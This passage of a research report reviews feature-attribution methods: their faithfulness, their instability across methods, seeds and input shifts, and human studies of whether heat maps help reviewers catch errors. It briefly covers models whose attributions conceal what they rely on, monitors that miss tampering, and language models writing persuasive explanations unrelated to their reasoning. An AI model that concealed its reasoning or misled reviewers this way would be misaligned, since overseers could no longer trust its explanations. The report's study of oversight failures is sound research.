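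Attention weights have prompted a similar dispute. Chaszczewicz describes experiments in which Jain and Wallace altered a model's attention weights and found that its output often stayed nearly the same. In one example, the model had to answer where Sandra was after she had gone to the garden. Jain and Wallace could move the highest weight from the garden to an irrelevant place and get almost the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the new weights separately for each example, so they had not produced a working alternative model. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a single model to use different weights across all examples, its weights could not move as far from the originals as the separately chosen ones had. They concluded that attention is not the only true explanation of a model's decision, but that the experiments had not shown it to be useless.

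A reviewer can allow for an attribution method's tendencies by first looking at its attributions on ordinary documents. If the opening word usually scores highly, a high score on that word is no reason for concern. A program that compares each case with normal ones makes this adjustment automatically, as long as the method has the same tendencies on normal and abnormal cases.

### Training models to have faithful attributions

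Developers influence how far attributions can be trusted. As Günther and colleagues note, they can build a model whose attributions conceal what it relies on. They can also try to build one whose attributions reveal what it relies on.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that researchers usually try to explain models whose training did nothing to make explanations faithful. Their company, Guide Labs, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, with attribution in mind. Julius Adebayo, who led the work on sanity checks, is a co-author.

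Deleting words to measure their effect creates inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. One way to address this is to replace random tokens with a special mask during training and teach the model to restore the missing text. Because the model sees masked text throughout training, an analyst can then mask a word to measure its effect without producing a strange input. But if the rest of the sentence makes the masked word obvious, the output may not change even though the model normally uses that word.

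The developers also inserted a layer between the main network and the output. It represents human-understandable concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The layer's contributions add up, so an analyst can divide the raw score for any output token exactly among the concepts and the unlabelled parts of the model. This is a stronger guarantee than an estimate made after training. But an exact sum does not prove that a concept's label correctly describes what activates it, and the unlabelled parts may contain what the reviewer is looking for.

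Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that larger models predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through them. These are the developer's own results, and they measure how well the concepts work, not whether the scores for input tokens are faithful. The approach also has to begin with training, so it cannot help a hospital or bank that needs to check a model it has already bought.

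## Why do attributions differ between methods, runs and similar inputs?

An unusual attribution is a reason to suspect the model only if the model caused it. Attributions also change when someone switches methods, reruns the same method, retrains the model, or alters the input imperceptibly. Some of these changes are errors. Others occur because the attributions correctly measure different things, or because there are real differences between models that give the same outputs.

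### Different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions in their work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the scores directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Instead, the data scientists compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

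The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features in two attributions:

- *feature agreement*, the share of the k features that appear in both lists;
- *rank agreement*, the share that appear in both lists at the same position;
- *sign agreement*, the share that appear in both with the same sign;
- *signed rank agreement*, the share that match in both position and sign.

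The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features, one with a rank correlation and the other with the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Suppose one method's top three reasons for a loan refusal are missed payments (+), income (−) and debts (+), and another method's are missed payments (+), debts (+) and age (−). Both lists include missed payments and debts, with the same signs, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 2/3. Only missed payments has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3.

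Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. Insufficient sampling cannot explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers either increased the number of samples until the scores stabilised or used far more than earlier work recommends.

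Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures the effect of a tiny change, while the second also accounts for the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each depends on different assumptions. This is too generous to some methods. LIME's straight-line fit can be poor, and a map that shows the same outline whatever the model's weights are is not useful for understanding the model.

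Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, most of whom had used attributions in their work, to choose between conflicting attributions for the defendants. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, including how recently its paper had appeared, and another third concerned which attribution better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible attributions, which may not be faithful to the model.

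Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted finding that 86% had no principled approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Repeated runs and retrained models

LIME and Kernel SHAP usually work from a random sample of altered inputs, so a second run on the same case can give different scores. This variation is error, since the model, the input and the question are the same. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.27, and each estimate varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.042, so the weaker feature scores higher in about 24% of runs. Using four times as many samples halves the standard deviations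 and reduces this to about 8%.

Some methods always give the same attributions when they are rerun on the same model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that this is true of SHAP on logistic regression, so any variation in the explanations must come from differences between models.

Retraining a model can change its attributions even when its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a bank records the same debt in two columns, so that x₁ always equals x₂. One training run gives the model 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another gives 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. The two models give every customer the same score, but for a customer at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), their attributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Both attributions are correct, because the models depend on the columns to different degrees. An error in the first column would change the first model's score nine times as much as the second's.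 *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) therefore treats such differences as useful information for choosing among models that perform equally well.

In boosted trees, a different random seed can change which of two correlated features appears more important. The algorithm adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The feature that the first tree happens to use absorbs the information the two share, which leaves less for the other to contribute. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) calculate from a simplified model of this process that the first feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.8 times as large. Random forests divide the credit more evenly because their trees do not build on one another.

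The same preprint reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings order features by their average importance over many cases, not by their attribution for a single case. The random seeds also changed which cases were in the test set, so retraining may not explain all of the instability.

Attributions can also change with the type of model, even when the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons between models that made the same predictions, the rank correlation of their SHAP values was below 0.5. In one illustration, boosted trees and logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions contribute most in the boosted trees and age contributes most in the logistic regression. The SHAP value for age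 can depend on the other features in a tree model but not in a linear one.

Thackshanaramana argues that this disagreement is not measurement noise, because it appears across all the datasets, several random seeds, and both SHAP and LIME. However, "the same predictions" means the same yes-or-no labels, so the models may still have given different probabilities. Models of the same type agreed perfectly when they shared a training set, but this may mean only that training produced nearly the same model twice. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* notes that boosted trees are deterministic unless the developer turns on random subsampling.

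Attributions for medical images vary similarly. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same network design twice on chest X-rays and compared the heat maps from the two networks. The table shows the similarity (SSIM) for the most and least repeatable of eight methods. XRAI, the most repeatable, scores whole regions of an image. The last column gives the similarity for networks trained specifically to locate the disease.

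| Condition | XRAI | SmoothGrad | Networks trained to locate the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

XRAI's similarity fell to 0.49 for collapsed lung and 0.75 for pneumonia between two different network designs. A radiologist could therefore see the highlighted area move after a software update that left the diagnosis unchanged. But the comparison with the last column is somewhat unfair, because the networks in that column were trained to mark the same area, while the classifiers could rely on different evidence. SSIM also gives low values to noisy maps, as Binder and colleagues found.

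### Nearly identical inputs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that heat maps can differ greatly between two photographs that look the same and receive the same label. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck in both versions, but the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it. The researchers had altered the image deliberately to cause this shift, but random noise also changed the maps. When they raised or lowered every pixel slightly at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average over 512 images. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The maps kept their general shape, so a person looking at them would notice less change than this figure suggests.

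The reason is geometric. An output can be thought of as the height of a landscape over the possible inputs, and a gradient as the direction of the steepest slope. Near a ridge or a crease, a small step can turn the slope sharply while the height barely changes. The function f = max(x₁, x₂) has a crease where the two features are equal:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) |
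|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0) | (0.26, 0.25) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.51) | (0.25, 0.26) |

The output is the same in both rows, but the gradient and integrated gradients give all the credit to one feature in the first row and to the other in the second. Shapley values hardly change because they also include what each feature would contribute without the other.

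When the input to a smooth model changes by a small step δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient never changes. Image networks have many boundaries where the gradient changes abruptly, and their inputs have thousands of pixels. Small changes to all the pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient's direction.

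Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the attribution methods are not broken. The gradient correctly describes the slope at each of the two images, and the slopes differ. A reviewer makes an error by taking the slope at one image as a description of how the model handles all similar images.

Ordinary changes in equipment can have similar effects. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a study by US Food and Drug Administration staff, tested two heat-map methods on 150 synthetic mammograms. The maps changed noticeably with radiation dose and rotation, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Individual outputs could still have changed, so some of the changes in the maps may have reflected changes in the model's response.

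### Equivalent models with shifted inputs

Attributions can also change when two models do the same calculation on differently recorded data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it out. If m is the added constant, w the weights and b the original bias, the new bias is

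b′ = b − w · m

The linear model f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 2 for the input (1, 0). Subtracting 1 from both features changes the input to (0, −1). Adding 5 to the model offsets this shift, so f′ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5 also outputs 0 − 3 + 5 = 2.

| Method | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Gradient × input | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) in both | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |
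| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The original attribution credits only x₁, while the shifted one gives x₁ zero and x₂ a negative value. Both calculations are correct. The baseline (0, 0) in the new units corresponds to (1, 1) in the old ones, so integrated gradients now compares the input with a different reference case. This change leads to an error if the user still believes that zero means what it did before. The error is easier to make with gradient × input because that method does not require the user to choose a baseline.

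Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that recognised handwritten digits. When they shifted the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], plain gradients stayed the same, but gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline stayed the same because the researchers set black to the new lowest pixel value.

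A black baseline did not help when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every input and adjusted the network to compensate, which made a cat appear in the heat map for a digit. A person would notice the cat, but they warn that a similar distortion in audio or text could be much harder to see.

Other choices in preparing data can change attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which grouping ages into bands changed the SHAP importance of features, even when the trained classifier stayed the same.

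### Can these differences be reduced?

Averaging repeated runs reduces sampling error, and reporting an interval shows how much remains. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* measures a "seed-noise floor", the difference that appears when only the random seed changes. An analyst can then ignore differences smaller than the floor. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each method 50 times on the same case to estimate the distribution of every feature's score. If two features' distributions overlap heavily, a reviewer should not rely on their order. But these intervals cover only the variation between runs, so a score can have a narrow interval even when the baseline is badly chosen.

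Averaging over retrained models addresses a different kind of variation. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging at least 25 models, which they say reduces reversals in the ranking to below 1%. They also test whether two features' average scores differ by more than chance:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √number of models)

If income scores 0.02 higher than debt on average over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.10, Z is 0.02 / (0.10 / 5) = 1. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the analyst reports a tie. That is a sensible summary of what this kind of training tends to produce, but it can mislead someone reviewing one deployed model, which may depend almost entirely on income.

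Smoothing makes attributions less sensitive to creases. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.2 gives about (0.51, 0.49) at one input and (0.49, 0.51) at the other. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) computes the attribution from a version of the network with rounded creases, which takes less computation than SmoothGrad. This largely restored manipulated maps, and the smoothed maps were harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad describes the model's average behaviour near the input, and the second method describes a slightly different model, so neither gives the original model's slope at the input.

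Using a fixed baseline makes results comparable over time, provided the developer records it in real-world terms (such as "no missed payments") and converts it whenever the data format changes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* also proposes training the model with an adjustable penalty for disagreement between attribution methods. Agreement doesn't prove that the attributions are faithful, because two methods can share a weakness.

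A stable attribution can be wrong. A program that highlighted the centre of every X-ray would be repeatable but reveal nothing about the model. XRAI, the most repeatable method in Arun and colleagues' study, failed their randomised-weights test because its maps for the trained network and a network with random weights were more alike than its maps for two different X-rays. Some of its repeatability may come from the image rather than from anything the networks learned.

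### What this means for flags

Random sampling makes it harder for a program to separate abnormal cases from normal ones. Suppose its suspicion scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and average 2 points higher for abnormal cases. The AUROC is 0.92, and at a 1% false alarm rate the program catches 37% of abnormal cases. If sampling adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC falls to 0.84 and the share of abnormal cases caught falls to 18%. More samples would recover some of the loss but require more computation for every case.

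Retraining and changes in data format can cause many false alarms at once. If the bank with the duplicated debt column replaced its first model with its second, a monitor that still used the first model's attributions as its reference would flag almost every customer, even though all the scores were the same. A change in pixel scale could have the same effect on an image monitor. The team has to recompute the reference attributions after each such change. It also has to check separately that the new model is sound, because otherwise the team may accept a new fault as normal.

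The choice of method can also hide an abnormality. In *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in computer security, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) compared the spread of attribution scores for normal and tampered images. The spread differed between the two groups with plain gradients, but integrated gradients showed no statistically significant difference. A monitor that used integrated gradients might therefore have missed the tampering.

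## Do attributions help people notice wrong predictions?

A faithful, stable attribution is useful for oversight only if the reader notices when something is wrong. Most experiments testing this use members of the public, who are easier to recruit in large numbers than doctors or fraud analysts. In some experiments, participants predict what a model will do. The assumption is that someone who understands a model can anticipate its mistakes. In others, participants see the model's output and accept or reject it, which is closer to a reviewer's job.

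### Predicting a classifier's output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each new photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones and the network's results on them: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw LRP heat maps for these examples, but not for the new photograph.

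Participants with heat maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per person. People in all groups overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right on 67% of the photographs when it was right on 43%. They anticipated 79% of its correct detections but less than half of its errors. The experiment was not designed to show whether the maps changed this pattern.

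The maps did change what participants noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw maps, 84% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among those who did not. People with maps mentioned colour and background less often. This focus could mislead them if a photograph's lighting or contrast caused the error, because a heat map cannot assign those to particular pixels. Maps were also of little use when the network failed to detect an object such as a horse, because there is usually little evidence for "horse" to highlight.

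Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people and three tasks. The first used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the image background. The second used a classifier that told two families of leaves apart by details that most people would not know to look for. The third used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its labels in the experiment were wrong.

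In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images without any maps. Some groups saw heat maps while studying, and one group saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the image, computed without the classifier. This group was a control, because any map might make people look more carefully. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds for some of the groups.

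| Task | No map | Map made without the classifier | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% | 74% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 54% | 56% |

The large gain on huskies and wolves supports using attributions to look for shortcuts. A person who sees snow highlighted in several pictures can turn that into a rule and apply it to the next picture. None of the six attribution methods tested helped on the fox task, which was the one about understanding a network's mistakes.

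Colin and colleagues think this happens because a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, the same limitation seen earlier with blurred backgrounds. Snow and grass look different, so viewers only need to know where to look. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, viewers still have to work out which property of the ears mattered. Consistent with this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The evidence comes from only three tasks, so this explanation is a reasonable hypothesis rather than an established rule.

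### Do more faithful maps help people more?

Colin and colleagues also scored each attribution method's faithfulness with a deletion test and compared the scores with how much each method had helped people. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, so a developer could not have used the scores to choose the most useful method. Faithfulness may still matter, because the methods also differed in how noisy and detailed their maps were, and deletion tests measure faithfulness imperfectly.

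In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by directly controlling how accurate the maps were. They showed 200 people wavy lines, each with a peak or valley added among many natural ones of similar size. A simulated AI labelled a line "A" if the added feature was a peak and "B" if it was a valley. A heat map over the line highlighted the added feature but did not show whether the peak or the valley mattered.

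For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it only partly overlapped the feature. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

| Overlap between map and feature | Correct predictions | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
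|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. So inaccurate maps hurt understanding, at least when people have no other information. But even with a perfect map and a simple rule, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels.

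Participants were also poor judges of whether a map had helped them. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of the group with 55% overlap, although both groups' predictions were close to guessing. A team therefore cannot rely on reviewers to report misleading attributions. The experiment had no group without maps, so it does not show whether the worst maps did harm or just failed to help.

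### Accepting and rejecting labels

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers animals and everyday objects, and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds. For each collection, one group saw only the photographs with the network's label and confidence score. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map (which highlights a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence high), or the three most similar training images with the same label.

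These results can be analysed with the signal detection measures introduced earlier. Rejecting a wrong label counts as a hit, and rejecting a right label counts as a false alarm. The table covers untampered photographs, half of which had wrong labels. d′ and c are calculated here from each group's overall percentages, so small differences between groups may be due to chance.

| Photographs | Help beyond the confidence score | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
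|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 60.8% | 14.4% | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 59.4% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | Extremal Perturbation | 60.3% | 13.3% | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Similar images | 63.3% | 10.7% | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Dogs | None | 41.7% | 24.9% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Dogs | Grad-CAM | 39.5% | 22.2% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Dogs | Extremal Perturbation | 32.5% | 21.0% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
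| Dogs | Similar images | 33.0% | 20.4% | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Neither kind of heat map increased the share of wrong labels that people caught. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM may have slightly raised sensitivity (the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones), but only because participants rejected fewer right labels, which would save a reviewer some time. For dogs, participants shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar images accepted more right labels and more wrong ones. They were more willing to agree with the network, but their sensitivity was no higher.

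This greater willingness to agree can raise overall accuracy when most of the network's labels are right. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate each group would be on the original collections, where most labels are right. On dogs, the group shown similar images had the highest accuracy, at 82.9%, even though it caught only a third of the wrong labels. The network labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. This group accepted 97.5% of those labels, compared with 86.7% for people who saw only the confidence score, which adds almost 8 percentage points to its overall accuracy. A company that compared only overall accuracy would therefore choose similar images, even though people using them miss more of the network's errors.

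On ImageNet, which shows everyday objects that most participants know, people working with the network were more accurate than an automatic rule that rejected the network's low-confidence labels. The rule was right 80.8% of the time, people with the confidence score 84.8%, and people with the best heat map 88.8%. On images of 120 dog breeds, which few participants can tell apart, the groups with heat maps and the group with only the confidence score all did worse than the automatic rule.

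One group saw a map of the most prominent object in the photograph, made by a program that had no access to the network. This group judged 72.1% of the ImageNet labels correctly, including those for the tampered photographs described below, compared with 72.6% for the group shown Grad-CAM and 72.4% for the group shown only the confidence score. None of the differences among the heat maps was statistically significant. Any help people got from the heat maps may therefore have come from having the object pointed out rather than from learning what the network relied on.

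#### Tampered images and expert viewers

A third of the photographs contained faint changes that made the network give a wrong label, and participants did not know which ones. On ImageNet, people shown similar images rejected 75.1% of these wrong labels, about 4 percentage points more than people shown only the confidence score. People shown heat maps did about as well as those shown only the confidence score, or slightly better. On dog photographs, every kind of visual explanation tended to make people accept more of the wrong labels. The heat maps usually highlighted a large part of the dog's body, which looks reasonable for almost any breed.

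These percentages are hit rates only, because every tampered photograph had a wrong label. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar images judged 76.7% of the labels correctly, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps judged 68.0% correctly. Familiarity with the method did not seem to make Grad-CAM more useful, but the groups were tiny, and no experts did the test without an explanation.

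The researchers also checked whether common automatic scores could predict which maps would help. These scores measure how well a map overlaps a hand-drawn box around the object, so plausible maps score higher. Their correlations with participants' accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Together with Colin's results, this suggests that neither plausibility scores nor faithfulness scores are a good substitute for testing a map with the people who will use it.

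### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Text might seem easier to review because people can read the highlighted words and judge whether they support the answer. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, showed 136 people eight questions about short passages, each with an answer presented as coming from an AI. Half the answers were wrong. Different groups saw words highlighted by integrated gradients or a version of LRP, words highlighted by other people, only the answer highlighted in the passage, a written explanation, or no explanation.

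Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as "Khagan", but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The LRP map highlighted the words "posthumously declared" just before that phrase, which makes the answer look well supported, although the passage is describing an honour and not a title.

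For the wrong answers, the human highlights came from people who had made the same kind of mistake and marked the words that seemed to justify it. Participants rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than those from integrated gradients.

| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| None | 79% |
| LRP | 73% |
| Human | 72% |
| Answer only | 72% |

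The differences in the table were not statistically significant and, with about 15 people in each group, could easily be due to chance. Even so, the table shows no sign that the highlights people found most helpful improved their judgement. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues warn that a good explanation for a wrong answer can persuade people to accept the answer.

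Part of this pattern comes from the study's design. When half of the answers are wrong, a suspicious person will do well without understanding anything, but would reject many good answers from a more accurate AI. The correlations also cannot show whether finding an explanation helpful made people careless, or whether careless people were more easily satisfied.

Other evidence suggests that highlighting itself can increase trust. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews using highlighted words. Highlights without a predicted label improved their performance slightly, and showing the label improved it much more. But even randomly chosen highlights increased people's trust in the machine's predictions.

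### A comparison with written explanations

Many AI systems now justify their outputs with written explanations, which are not feature attributions. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Experiments on written explanations are relevant here because they separate the effect of a persuasive explanation from the effect of information about the model.

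In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Analyses not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

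In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately, and some saw written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right.

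Participants still treated agreement between the two sources as evidence, and followed the advice more when they saw it. Seeing the sources disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but Mishra and colleagues describe this too as participants following the advice more, whether or not it was right.

Both can be true because following the AI's advice more often, even indiscriminately, raises accuracy when most of the advice is right. If the AI were right only half the time, following its advice more often would not improve accuracy.

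### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations reduced overreliance when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task oneself. On this view, people who accept a wrong answer may have decided that checking was not worth the effort, rather than been fooled by it.

Suppose 10% of an AI's answers are wrong, and catching a wrong answer saves five minutes of later work. Checking an answer then saves 30 seconds on average, if the check always works. If the reviewer can only check an answer by redoing the task, and that takes a minute, they have no reason to check. If an explanation reduces the check to ten seconds, checking is worthwhile, so the reviewer should catch more errors without any change in attitude or skill.

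A heat map often doesn't reduce the effort of checking a prediction. To check a dog's breed, a person still has to know what distinguishes that breed, even if the map clearly highlights the dog's head. Pafla and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that feature scores may indicate what was relevant but typically don't let people verify the AI's recommendation. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim independently than on whether they had an explanation.

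Attributions are more likely to help when the evidence is hard to find but easy to recognise. Pafla and colleagues suggest that their passages, of at most 175 words, may have been too short for highlights to save any effort. The instruction hidden in a scientific paper was easy to recognise once attribution had located it. The husky task is similar, because snow is obvious once a map highlights it.

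There is also some evidence that attributions help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones in ordinary decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations based on feature importance led people to adopt more correct advice without making them less likely to override incorrect advice. In signal detection terms, the false alarm rate fell while the hit rate held steady, so sensitivity improved. Reviewers would waste less time on good outputs, but they would not catch more bad ones.

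### Combining the experiments

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues pooled the results of separate experiments and found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions had no significant effect on people's performance. The estimated difference was about 0.07 standard deviations. According to Pafla and colleagues, only nine of the hundreds of studies considered for the meta-analysis met its criteria, which included measuring how well people performed without AI.

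If that estimate is right, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person without them about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. Reliably detecting this effect would take roughly 3,200 people in each group, far more than in any of the experiments above, so their null results cannot rule out a small average benefit. The effect may also differ widely between tasks, as in Colin's results for huskies and foxes.

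Mishra and colleagues also cite a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This suggests that adding a reviewer to an accurate model will not automatically improve its decisions, but the meta-analysis concerns AI assistance in general and does not isolate the effect of explanations, let alone attributions.

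Both meta-analyses concern overall performance, not missed errors. To find out whether attributions help people notice wrong predictions, researchers would need to pool hit rates and false alarm rates separately, but many experiments do not report them.

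## What happens when clinicians and fraud analysts review predictions with explanations?

Unlike most participants in the experiments so far, doctors and fraud analysts usually know what good evidence for an answer looks like. They can also compare a prediction with a patient's history or a customer's earlier purchases. If attributions help anyone catch a model's errors, they should help these reviewers.

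### A biased model with a visible clue

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

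The clinicians assessed the first two patients alone, the next six with predictions from an AI model, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. The map therefore appears to have been faithful to the model, and any clinician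 could see that it highlighted the wrong areas for pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell when they saw a model's predictions.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A clinician who recognised the fault could have ignored the biased model and stayed at about 73% accuracy. The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that the biased predictions led clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this.

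### Why did clinicians miss it?

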